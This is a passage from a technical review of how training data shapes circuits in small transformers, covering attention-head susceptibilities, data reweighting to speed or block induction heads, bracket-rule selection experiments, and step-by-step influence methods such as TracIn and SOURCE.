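Training runs are also sensitive to small disturbances, even when the seed is fixed. A change in the first 500 steps alters all later weights, and thousands of steps later the two runs may differ in many ways that have little to do with induction. Some of these differences could make the circuit form earlier or later. To find out how large such shifts usually are, researchers would have to disturb the run in irrelevant ways and repeat the whole comparison with several seeds. Until then, it is hard to say how unusual a shift of about 2,000 steps is.

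The shaded band in the chart of the BIF is a 90% interval that Lee and colleagues calculated by resampling their SGLD draws. It shows how precisely they estimated the BIF in the control run, so it cannot show how the time of formation varies between training runs either.

The results from the late windows are more convincing than those from the early ones. In two separate late windows, the induction score rose sharply while the extra weight was applied, which would be unlikely if the weight had no effect. The delays after the early windows appeared thousands of steps after the intervention, so an accidental difference between the runs could more easily explain them.

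If the early harm also appears with other seeds, it would matter for curriculum learning, which tries to speed up training by presenting data in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Curriculum learning has had limited success, and a common explanation is that gradient descent already learns simple things before complex ones, whatever order the data come in. Lee and colleagues suggest that changing influence is the mechanism behind this implicit curriculum, since different data become important as the model develops. In this one run, emphasising repetition at the start of training delayed induction heads, even though a developer might choose that order to make them form early.

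### A class of tokens and not particular texts

Lee and colleagues describe the intervention as giving extra weight to the same subset of data at different times. But unlike "dog" in the linear network, the same texts usually do not recur. Spread evenly over 15,000 steps, 13 million sequences is about 870 per step, or about 430,000 in each 500-step window. If the model saw each sequence once, the intervention gave extra weight to different texts in each window, and only the kind of token stayed the same.

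The result is therefore about induction patterns as a class. The texts in the window from step 4,000 to 4,500 are a random selection from the same data set as those from step 0 to 500, so their content is unlikely to explain why one window helped and the other did harm. The experiment doesn't show that any particular text had a noticeable effect. To show this, researchers would have to give extra weight to a few chosen texts and leave the weight of the other induction patterns in the same batches unchanged.

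The averages in the experiment on Pythia-14M have the same limitation. An average correlation of 0.1 between two classes could mean that every pair of tokens has a correlation of about 0.1, or that one pair in ten has a correlation close to 1 and the others have none. In the second case, a small group of tokens would account for the whole relationship, and the class average would not show this.

Tokens in induction patterns share properties other than repetition. They tend to come late in a text, because something must appear before it can be repeated, and names and topical words are probably common among them. Giving induction patterns extra weight therefore also gives extra weight to tokens with these properties. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to compare repeated and non-repeated tokens of the same kind at the same positions.

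The class may also be too broad. Some repeated pairs are so common in the language that a model can predict them from memory, and only the rarer ones require it to look back at the earlier text. If the circuit forms mainly in response to rare pairs, giving extra weight to those alone might bring the transition forward by more than 2,000 steps.

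## Susceptibilities of attention heads, and reweighting data to help or block a circuit

Lee and colleagues used a pattern-matching rule to choose which tokens received extra weight. Researchers can also choose tokens by how the model's attention heads respond to them. Baker and colleagues measured how every head responded to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One pattern in these responses picks out both the induction circuit and the repeated tokens that the circuit helps to predict. Wang and Murfet then used this pattern to decide which tokens to weight more or less in new training runs.

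Both studies use the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues found the stages LM1 to LM5. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, about 3 million weights, and none of the processing layers that most transformers place between attention layers. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of The Pile. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so it splits many words into pieces, such as "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". Earlier work had established what most of its heads do. In the usual notation, 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer, because both counts start at zero.

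| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Previous-token heads |
| 0:5 | Current-token head, which attends to the current position |
| 1:6 and 1:7 | Induction heads |
| 1:0 to 1:5 | Multigram heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens |

### The response matrix

The response matrix has a row for each head and a column for each token in its context. Each entry is a per-token susceptibility, which measures how the head responds when the data shift slightly towards that token. Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections, which include computer code, patents, emails and court opinions. They analysed the two layers separately. To put all heads on the same scale, they subtracted each head's mean and divided by its standard deviation.

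An invented matrix with two heads and four tokens shows what they were looking for.

| | Repeated token | Word ending | Word start | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Other head | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |

This matrix is the sum of two simpler patterns. In the first, both heads respond in the same way, with the values 4, 4, −4 and −4. In the second, they respond in opposite ways: the induction head has −1, 1, 0 and 0, and the other head has 1, −1, 0 and 0. Singular value decomposition finds such patterns in a matrix of any size:

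$$\chi=\sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

Here $u_\alpha$ is a list with one number for each head, $v_\alpha$ is a list with one number for each token, and the singular value $\sigma_\alpha$ gives the strength of the pattern. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to one. In the example, the first pattern has a singular value of about 11.3, and the second has $u_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, $v_2=(-1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and $\sigma_2=2$. A pattern's share of the total variance is proportional to the square of its singular value, so the first accounts for 97% and the second for 3%.

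Statisticians call these patterns principal components. Each one pairs a pattern in the data with a structure in the weights, because shifting the data along $v_\alpha$ changes the heads only along $u_\alpha$. In the example, a shift towards word endings and away from repeated tokens moves the two heads in opposite directions.

### What the second component separates

The first component is about as dominant in the real model as in the example, accounting for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. All heads respond alike in this component, with positive values for word endings, repeated tokens and closing brackets, and negative values for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model has learned to divide a stream of tokens into words.

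The second component accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. In its data pattern, word endings have positive values and induction patterns have negative ones. Its head pattern is positive for 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 and negative for the other eleven heads. The five positive heads are the induction circuit, if we include the current-token head. The calculation uses no information about what any head does, yet it divides the heads the same way the earlier tests did. Baker and colleagues found the same division in three more models with different starting weights, although different heads form the circuit in each.

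Baker and colleagues count a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in ordinary text and the pair contains no very common tokens such as "the". Wang and Murfet give an example from the summary of a biology paper on the enzyme "cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha". The strongest negative values fall on rare biological terms like this one, but only from their second appearance onward, so the component responds to the repetition of these terms and not just to their rarity.

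Baker and colleagues found that this component hardly changed over ten random draws of tokens, which suggests that it isn't an accident of the sample, even though it explains so little of the variance. They also analyzed each head's average response to whole text collections at many points in training, and the second component of that analysis also separated the induction heads from the multigram heads.

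The signs are harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues take negative values to mean support for a token and positive values to mean suppression, so they conclude from the second component that the circuit promotes repeated tokens while the other heads suppress them. But Wang and Murfet note that the average response to induction patterns is positive for every head, so the heads differ in the size of their response, not its sign. Taken literally, these signs mean that the induction heads also suppress repeated tokens, but less than the multigram heads do. Both values are positive in the invented matrix too, with 3 for the induction head and 5 for the other head. The circuit appears to promote these tokens only if one chooses to subtract the much larger first component.

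### How the component grows as the circuit forms

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these responses through training. They combined all 16 heads and 260,000 tokens in one matrix and looked most closely at four checkpoints. At step 900, the first component accounted for 98.8% of the variance, so the heads differed little from one another. By the end of training, its share had fallen to 95.2%.

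The change along the second component came late. Induction patterns did not stand apart from other tokens in this direction at step 9,000, but they clearly did by step 17,500. These steps are close to the beginning and end of LM4, the stage in which the induction heads form. Between them, the component's share of the variance among induction patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The heads' average susceptibility to induction patterns had started to change earlier. It was small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and rose fast from some point before step 10,000. Earlier work on the same model found that the induction heads gradually get better at reading from the previous-token heads from about step 2,000 onwards, while most of the rise in the induction score comes in LM4. The slow rise in susceptibility may therefore reflect the parts of the circuit connecting. However, the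 averages for other kinds of token, such as word starts and word endings, also changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. The slow rise could be part of this general change, which affects all heads, and have little to do with induction.

Wang and colleagues also found a structure that nobody had described. They mapped tokens with UMAP, a method that places items close together in a flat picture if their measurements are similar. In these maps, spaces and line breaks that follow a run of spaces form a separate group, called the "spacing fin". Tokens further out in this group tend to have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model has learned to count spaces, at least roughly.

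This comes closer to discovering an unknown transition than the experiments by Lee and colleagues, who looked for a circuit they already knew. But Wang and colleagues could not say how the model does the counting or which heads are responsible. The group also developed differently in the other three models. All of them ended up with it, but it broke away from the remaining tokens in only one. UMAP can produce spurious groups, so Wang and colleagues redrew the maps with a wide range of settings and kept only what appeared in all of them.

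Wang and Murfet tested whether they could remove this structure by changing the training text. They replaced every run of spaces with a single space and trained a new model. On ordinary text, its responses to long runs of spaces were spread out and no longer in a coherent order. Next they tried to create a similar structure for brackets. They replaced each closing curly bracket in the training text, half of the time, with a run of up to 50 such brackets. In the new model, the brackets formed a group that was also ordered by how many brackets came before each one.

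The second result is less clear than the first. Wang and Murfet mapped the new model's responses to the altered text, but the original model's responses to ordinary text, where long runs of curly brackets are presumably rare. Some of the difference between the two maps may therefore come from the texts rather than the models. Mapping the original model's responses to the altered text would have shown how much of the difference came from the texts.

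### Solving for a change in the data

For these edits, Wang and Murfet looked at the maps and decided by hand what to change. They also propose a way to calculate the change, which they call patterning. To first order, a small change in the data changes the heads according to

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh.$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in the importance of the tokens, and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in one number per head. That number is the average rise in the loss when only this head's weights vary. (The formula leaves out a constant factor.) Anyone who studies a model's structure reads the equation from right to left, from a change in the data to the response of the heads. Wang and Murfet choose the response first and solve for the data:

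$$dh=\chi^\dagger\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix is not square. Because there are 16 heads and many more tokens, many different changes in the data would produce the same response, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If no change can produce the target response exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

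Suppose that only the first two tokens in the invented matrix can change in importance, and that the aim is to lower the number for the induction head by 0.2 and raise the number for the other head by 0.2. The changes $h_1$ for the repeated token and $h_2$ for the word ending must satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\5&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\h_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.2\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

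The solution is $h_1=0.1$ and $h_2=-0.1$, so the repeated token should count for slightly more and the word ending for slightly less. Substituting these values gives $0.3-0.5=-0.2$ and $0.5-0.3=0.2$, as required. If both tokens counted for 0.1 more, both heads would move by 0.8, which is four times as far for the same amount of change in the data. This is because the heads respond much more strongly to changes that move them in the same direction.

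The singular value decomposition shows why. Written with it, the patterning equation becomes

$$dh=\sum_\alpha\frac{1}{\sigma_\alpha}\,(u_\alpha\cdot d\mu_{\text{target}})\,v_\alpha.$$

The solution splits the target into components and divides each by its singular value, so weak components need large changes in the data. This division also amplifies errors in the estimated matrix. Wang and Murfet avoid much of this problem by aiming at a single component. If the target is $u_2$, the solution is proportional to $v_2$, and $\sigma_2$ affects only its overall size. The way to affect the induction circuit is therefore to change each token's importance in proportion to its value in the second data pattern.

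Wang and Murfet predict that giving repeated tokens more weight should speed up the circuit's formation, and giving them less should delay or prevent it. They base this on the data, where repeated tokens are at the negative end of the second component. The equation alone does not determine which direction would help the circuit. In the example, shifting weight from the word ending to the repeated token lowers the number for the induction head, which means that the head's weights can vary more freely without raising the loss. It is not obvious that this freedom in a finished head should make such a head form sooner in a new run, and Wang and Murfet do not derive it.

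### Training with repeated tokens weighted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times

Wang and Murfet tested this prediction as follows.

1. They took the original model after training and computed the susceptibility of each of its 16 heads to every token in about 4,000 steps' worth of training text.
2. They projected these 16 numbers onto the second component, which left one value for each token.
3. They turned this value into a weight. Tokens below −2 received the full weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1. In between, the weight changed in a straight line, so a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5 in the version with a full weight of 4.
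4. They trained four new models for each version, 16 in all, and multiplied the loss on each token by its weight throughout. The models went through the same text about five times, up to roughly step 20,000.

These weights follow the patterning equation only loosely. The equation would also change the weight of word endings, which Wang and Murfet left unchanged. It holds for very small changes, but they removed tokens from the loss entirely or quadrupled their weight. The head pattern is also less clear than in the analysis by Baker and colleagues, because this version combines both layers. Its values are mostly positive in the first layer and mostly negative in the second, and the circuit's heads stand out only as the most positive in their own layer. The experiment therefore tests whether tokens at one end of the component matter to the circuit, but not whether the equation predicts the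 size of the effect.

| Full weight | Induction heads (four runs) | Second component's share of variance (one run) | Loss on ordinary text (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely absent | 0.98% | Highest |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% | Lowest |
| 2 | Earlier and with higher induction scores | 2.88% | In between |
| 4 | Earlier and with higher induction scores, often three heads | 2.16% | In between |

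The result was similar for the previous-token heads. In the models with a weight of 0, the heads' average susceptibility to induction patterns was about a tenth of its usual size.

This is better evidence that a kind of data can speed up or delay the circuit than the timed experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used a single seed. It also shows that the data weights carry over to other models, since Wang and Murfet computed them on one model and applied them to new ones with different initializations.

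The share of variance is a poor measure of the circuit's strength. It was lower with a weight of 4 than with a weight of 1, even though those models often had more induction heads. The estimate also depends on the sampler. For the original model, Wang and colleagues reported 2.62%, while Wang and Murfet, who used smaller steps and more draws, reported 2.24%. Only the fall to 0.98% is large enough to be informative.

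Wang and Murfet write in their conclusion that a weight of 0 prevented the circuit from forming "entirely". Their results section is rightly more cautious. In the original run, the stage in which induction heads form lasted until about step 17,000, and the new runs stopped at about step 20,000, so a circuit that took twice as long to form would not have appeared. Tokens between −2 and 0 also kept part of their weight, so predicting repeated text well still lowered the loss somewhat, which might have been enough for the circuit to form eventually.

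### The missing comparisons

Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a control with a random reweighting of equal size. This control would show how much any large disturbance of the loss shifts the circuit's formation.

A general disturbance to training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because weights of 0 and 4 both disturb training but had opposite effects on the circuit. The two experiments with runs of spaces and brackets also serve as a rough control. They changed the data in ways unrelated to induction, and the average responses to most kinds of token, including induction patterns, stayed much the same. However, those experiments edited the text instead of the weights, and the size of the change is hard to compare.

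A random control would still not show whether the susceptibilities were needed. Wang and Murfet estimate that computing them for this experiment took 7.7 billion passes through the model, about 500 times the compute used to train it. A simple program can find repeated pairs in the same text with almost no compute, but Wang and Murfet did not test weights from such a program. If those weights affected the circuit just as much, the susceptibilities would have only confirmed what researchers already knew about induction heads. If the susceptibility weights worked better, they would contain information beyond where pairs repeat, such as which repeated pairs matter most.

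Ordinarily trained models had the lowest loss on ordinary text because only they were trained on exactly that objective. The model with a weight of 0 had the highest loss, as expected of a model that can hardly continue repeated phrases. Its loss separated from the ordinary model's at about the time the circuit would normally form. The model with a weight of 4 had more and stronger induction heads but was not a better language model overall, and its loss separated from the ordinary model's earlier.

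The overall loss is an average, so it does not show whether the model with a weight of 0 lost anything besides induction. Its heads also responded differently to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not completely specific. Measuring the loss on non-repeated tokens alone would show whether these differences mattered. Wang and Murfet ran a similar check on the model trained without runs of spaces. Its loss was slightly higher than the original model's on ordinary text, but nearly the same once they removed the runs from the test text too.

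### Weights from a finished model

The experiment can't show when in training the repeated tokens matter, because the weights come from a model that already has the circuit and apply throughout the new run. Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on induction patterns sped up the circuit's formation if it came shortly before the heads would normally form, but seemed to delay it if it came at the very beginning. A constant weight of 4 covers both periods, so it could speed up formation either by helping at every step or by helping enough later in training to outweigh some early harm. Only runs with the weights switched on for part of the time could distinguish these explanations.

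Computing the weights at an earlier checkpoint would not solve this problem. At step 9,000, induction patterns were not yet distinct along the second component, so the same procedure would probably pick out other tokens or give a much weaker signal. The method can identify the data that a finished circuit responds to, but it needs a model that has already been through the transition before it can help cause the transition in another. Wang and Murfet see weights that change during training as the next step, and suggest that applying them only in short critical periods may be enough.

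So far, the method has been applied to larger models but not to changing weights. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are correct. The rows of the matrix were the losses on easy, normal and hard test questions instead of attention heads. On easy questions, the better answer is the longer or more formatted one, while on hard questions the worse answer is. The target was to do better on the hard questions by giving up some performance on the easy ones.

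After retraining with the new weights, accuracy averaged over five seeds rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. Overall accuracy barely changed. So the patterning equation can produce a chosen change in behaviour in a model about 3,000 times larger than the original one. The experiment measured only losses and accuracy, so it does not show which internal structures changed or whether any formed abruptly.

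Wang, Donoway and Murfet also used the same data weights to reduce the bias in versions of the model with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and with partial success in a model from a different family. A developer could therefore compute data weights on a small trained model and use them to train a larger one, which would avoid training the larger model twice.

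## Bracket sequences that decide which of two algorithms a model learns

Wang and Murfet reweighted repeated tokens, which changed how early and how strongly a known circuit formed. They also tested whether the training data can determine which of two algorithms a model learns when both fit the data perfectly. The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets.

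### Two rules that fit every training string

The Equal-Count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The Nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `()))` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Held out |

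Every string that satisfies Nested also satisfies Equal-Count. Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly with either rule. Li and colleagues then tested each model on 1,000 held-out strings that satisfied Equal-Count but not Nested. Held-out accuracy is the share of these strings that the model rejects, so it is 1 for a model that follows Nested and 0 for one that follows Equal-Count.

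Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, and every model classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the held-out strings, 66 models had an accuracy of exactly 0 and 28 had an accuracy of at least 0.9. The outcome depended on the number of layers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and chance. In some cases, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data shifted held-out accuracy by more than 0.9.

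Another 18 models, all with one layer, accepted a held-out string if it began with an opening bracket. They scored about 0.55, because roughly 55% of the held-out strings begin with a closing bracket.

### How a sample can tip the choice

If two solutions have the same loss, the loss terms in the free energy formula cancel and the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are

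$$\frac{P(\text{Nested})}{P(\text{Equal-Count})}\approx n^{\lambda_{EQ}-\lambda_N},$$

where $\lambda_{EQ}$ and $\lambda_N$ are the two LLCs. With 200,000 samples, an LLC only 0.5 lower gives odds of about 450 to 1.

The outcome of real training is far less certain, since the same data can produce either rule with different seeds. Wang and Murfet therefore rely on a weaker assumption, that training finds a solution less often when the data make that solution more complex. Assuming equal loss is also a simplification. Even a model that classifies every string correctly has a small loss, because it never assigns a probability of exactly one. Over 200,000 samples, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the log-odds by 20, as much as a difference of 1.6 in the LLC.

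To find data that would change the balance, Wang and Murfet measured how each sample affects the complexity of each solution. Their observable, the average rise in loss when all the weights vary near a solution, is proportional to the estimated LLC. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility of such an observable as "a kind of 'rate of change'" of the LLC. A positive susceptibility at the Nested solution is meant to indicate that giving the sample more weight makes Nested more complex.

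A sample tips the choice only if it affects the two solutions differently, as these invented values show.

| Sample | Susceptibility at Nested | Susceptibility at Equal-Count | Gap | More weight favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Equal-Count |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | Nested |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Neither |

The susceptibility gap is the value at Equal-Count minus the value at Nested. Sample C has the largest susceptibilities, but it makes both solutions more complex by the same amount. To favour Nested, Wang and Murfet apply the patterning equation with a target that lowers the number for Nested and raises the one for Equal-Count equally. The solution is

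$$dh\propto(a+b)\,\chi^{EQ}-(b+c)\,\chi^{N},$$

where $a$ is the sum of the squared susceptibilities at Nested, $c$ is the same sum at Equal-Count, and $b$ is the sum of the products of the two. Wang and Murfet reduce this to the gap by assuming that $b$ is zero and that $a$ equals $c$. The second assumption is enough, because the two factors are then equal whatever the value of $b$.

### Almost nested and almost equal strings

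Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of the models Li and colleagues had trained. These models had two or three layers and ranged from Equal-Count to Nested. For each string, Wang and Murfet averaged the susceptibilities over the three models with the highest held-out accuracy (all about 0.91) and over the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0). They then looked at the strings whose two averages differed most.

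Two types stood out among the strings that both rules reject:

- **Almost nested** strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. They had much higher susceptibilities at Nested, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.
- **Almost equal** strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other. In addition, at every point, closing brackets have been ahead for at least as many steps as opening ones. An example is `))(())`. They had higher susceptibilities at Equal-Count, so adding them should favour Nested.

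Both rules reject both types, so these strings give the model no evidence about which rule is right. The test is therefore more demanding than one that adds held-out strings with the correct label, because those would rule out Equal-Count directly.

For the retraining, Wang and Murfet wrote a recipe for each type of string and generated new strings from it, instead of using the weights from the patterning equation. They also used some judgement in choosing the types. On the side that favours Nested, the most extreme strings were ones that both rules accept, but these had no pattern that Wang and Murfet could easily describe, so they chose rejected strings that were nearly as extreme. The retraining therefore tests their descriptions of the strings, which the susceptibilities suggested, and not the calculated weights.

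In the first new data set, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 rejected strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. About 0.5% of random strings are almost nested, so this made them roughly 70 times as common. In the second, they removed 67,100 rejected strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. That would add 76,000 strings, so either the data set grew or one of the figures is wrong. Either way, about 70% of the rejected strings were now almost equal, compared with about 3.7% of random strings.

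They trained 100 models on each data set, combining ten sets of initial weights with ten orders of the data.

| Training data | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

With almost nested strings added, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The original data had produced a mixture, so chance can't explain this result. Almost equal strings had a weaker effect, which Wang and Murfet say is because these strings were already more common in the original data. Adding more of a common type should matter less than adding more of a rare one.

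The mean of 0.497 is also harder to interpret. Wang and Murfet report that more models learned Nested, but a model could reach a similar score with a shortcut. According to the recipe, every almost equal string begins with a closing bracket, and no accepted string does. A model could therefore reject any string that begins with a closing bracket and count the brackets in all other strings. This model would classify all the training data correctly and score about 0.55 on the held-out strings.

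Li and colleagues did not find the first-bracket rule in the two- and three-layer models they checked, but the new data made the first bracket much more informative. Wang and Murfet could have tested for this rule by splitting the held-out strings by first bracket. A model that had learned Nested would reject both groups, while one that used the first-bracket rule would reject only the strings that begin with a closing bracket.

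### The LLC prediction that failed

Wang and Murfet also checked whether the new data changed the LLCs as intended. They estimated the LLC of 15 of the original models, all with three layers, on each of the three data sets.

As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the LLC substantially in models with high held-out accuracy and hardly changed it in those with low accuracy. The almost equal strings were expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count models, but they lowered it in all the models, and far more in those that followed Nested. Nested still became simpler relative to Equal-Count, so the retrained models shifted in the predicted direction, but for a different reason.

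This is a partial success for the susceptibility gap, which predicts only a relative change, and Wang and Murfet found one. A string can have a large gap because its susceptibility is high at Equal-Count or because it is low at Nested, so a fall in the LLC of Nested models is consistent with how they chose the strings. They did not expect the LLC of Equal-Count models to fall. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes very small ones, which is plausible because they replaced about two thirds of the rejected strings.

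The structure of the strings may explain why the main effect was on Nested. All the strings have an even length, so unequal counts of opening and closing brackets must differ by at least two. Both types differ by exactly two, so they are equally close to passing for a model that counts. They differ much more under the Nested rule, which an almost equal string breaks with its first bracket and an almost nested string breaks only in its last two. If this explanation is right, the almost equal strings favoured Nested by giving it easy cases, as Wang and Murfet also conclude from the LLCs.

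A further possible cause is that the susceptibility formula leaves out part of the change. It tracks the rise in loss on the original data, while Wang and Murfet estimated the new LLCs from the loss on the new data. These can move in opposite directions. Take a model with a single weight, a loss with a curvature of 1, and the sampler settings they used for this task, $n\beta=100$ and $\gamma=500$. The estimated LLC is

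$$\frac12\times\frac{100}{100+500}\approx0.083.$$

If new data raise the curvature to 1.5, the draws stay closer to the solution. The same quantity then falls to 0.077 when computed with the old loss but rises to 0.115 with the new one. A positive susceptibility therefore does not guarantee a higher LLC on the new data. This may have contributed to the failure, although it doesn't explain why the almost nested strings behaved as predicted.

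The example also shows that the estimate can differ from the LLC, which is one half for this weight at any positive curvature. In theory, giving more weight to some strings can't change the LLC of a solution that fits every string perfectly, as long as no kind of string disappears from the data. The reweighting multiplies the loss near that solution by a factor between two fixed positive limits, so the low-loss volume shrinks at the same rate. But a steeper basin still has less volume and therefore less posterior probability. The new data could shift the posterior as Wang and Murfet intended, but through terms that comparing LLCs leaves out.

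LLC estimates also call for caution more generally. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that in a language model with about a billion weights, the sampler with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The bracket models have up to about 153,000 weights and may behave differently. Wang and Murfet do not report whether the draws around a Nested model still followed the Nested rule, which they could have tested with the held-out strings.

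### Why the result does not date a transition

The retraining results are strong evidence that a kind of sample can change which of two solutions a model learns, even when both solutions treat that sample alike. They do not show when during training this happens, because Wang and Murfet changed the data from the first step and report the accuracy of the trained models. A model that ends up with Equal-Count might never have started to learn Nested, might have learned it and then lost it, or might have missed a late switch from Equal-Count to Nested.

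Such late switches are plausible, because Li and colleagues found that models that settled on Nested often did so long after learning to classify the training strings. Equal-Count, by contrast, could stabilise at about the same time as performance on ordinary strings. So even on the original data, a model's final rule is weak evidence of the rule it followed earlier.

The theory also does not predict when a model would switch from one rule to the other. The Bayesian phase transitions described earlier required a difference in loss. When the losses are equal, the LLC term favours the same solution at every sample size, by a margin that grows with the number of samples. A switch during training would need another explanation, such as a small difference in loss or the path that gradient descent takes through the weights.

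Researchers could find out when the strings matter by adding them only for short periods, as in the timed experiment on induction patterns. If almost nested strings prevented the model from learning Nested only when added before a certain step, that step would mark the end of the period in which the data could still change which algorithm the model learned.

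## Methods that follow influence step by step through a training run

Some methods follow the updates in a training run, taking the samples in the order the run used them and estimating how each one affected the model. Measuring influence at a single checkpoint would not show when the added bracket strings mattered, because it describes the weights near that checkpoint and not the updates that led there.

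### Adding up the effect of each update

The simplest of these methods is TracIn. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives it for a run that uses one training sample per step. TracIn measures the loss on a test sample before and after every step and attributes the change to the training sample used in that step. A training sample's influence is the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used it. The influences of all the training samples add up to the fall in test loss over the whole run.

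For small steps, the change in loss is roughly the learning rate times the product of two gradients:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i,j)=\sum_{t\in S_i}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell_j(w_t)^\top\nabla\ell_i(w_t).$$

Here $i$ is the training sample, $j$ the test sample, $S_i$ the set of steps that used sample $i$, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$. A positive value means the training sample helps, the opposite of the sign convention for the BIF.

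The model from the earlier example has one weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ on each number $x$. This time the weight starts at 0, and the model trains on two copies of the number 4, one after the other, with a learning rate of 0.5. The test sample is also 4.

| Step | Weight | Test loss | Fall in loss | TracIn formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0 to 2 | 8 to 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Second copy | 2 to 3 | 2 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

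The formula overshoots because these steps are large. On a network with 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step.

Few researchers have the weights from every step, so the practical version computes the gradient product at saved checkpoints and adds up the results. In a test on small labelled pictures, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures a wrong label and ranked every training picture by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for classical influence functions. An early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the model learned to recognise these classes at different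 times.

### What later training does to an earlier update

TracIn does not predict what would happen without a sample. In the example, removing either copy of the number 4 leaves a single step from 0 to 2 and a final loss of 2 instead of 0.5. Both copies therefore make the same difference of 1.5 to the final model, but TracIn credits the first with four times as much as the second. To predict the effect of a removal, one has to follow how the later steps change it. This approach is called unrolling. If the run skips sample $i$ at step $s$ only, the loss on sample $j$ at the end of training rises by approximately

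$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell_j(w_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell_i(w_s),$$

where $w_T$ are the final weights and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$. The gradient on the right, times the learning rate, is the push that the sample gave the weights. Each factor in the brackets describes what one later step does to that push. In the example, the first copy moves the weight by 2, and the second step halves this to 1. The second copy moves the weight by 1, and nothing follows.

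Exact unrolling needs the weights from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model it had been applied to by then had 300,000 weights. The paper's method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, a sample's effect on the weights in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ then shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, so later training erases it faster where the curvature is higher. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, almost none of the effect remains where the curvature is 1, but 90% remains where it is 0.01.

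With a single segment, SOURCE is close to the damped influence function with a damping constant of $1/(\eta K)$, or 0.1 in this example. The training run therefore determines the damping constant, which researchers otherwise have to choose. Bae and colleagues mostly used six checkpoints in three equal segments, on models with up to 120 million weights. When they trained networks for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, TracIn predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, and SOURCE did best.

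A transition in the middle of a segment would violate the assumption of constant gradients and curvature. Placing segment boundaries before and after the transition would help, but SOURCE may still underestimate the influence of the samples that start it. Just before a transition, the loss often has negative curvature in the direction in which the new structure grows. In the two-weight network from the earlier examples, this curvature is about −1 while both weights are near zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies an earlier push by 1.1, so the push grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps. SOURCE uses the Gauss-Newton version of the Hessian, which has no negative curvature. This makes the calculation stable, but it means that SOURCE's factors can shrink or preserve a push but never enlarge it.

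### Early and late data in a short run of Pythia

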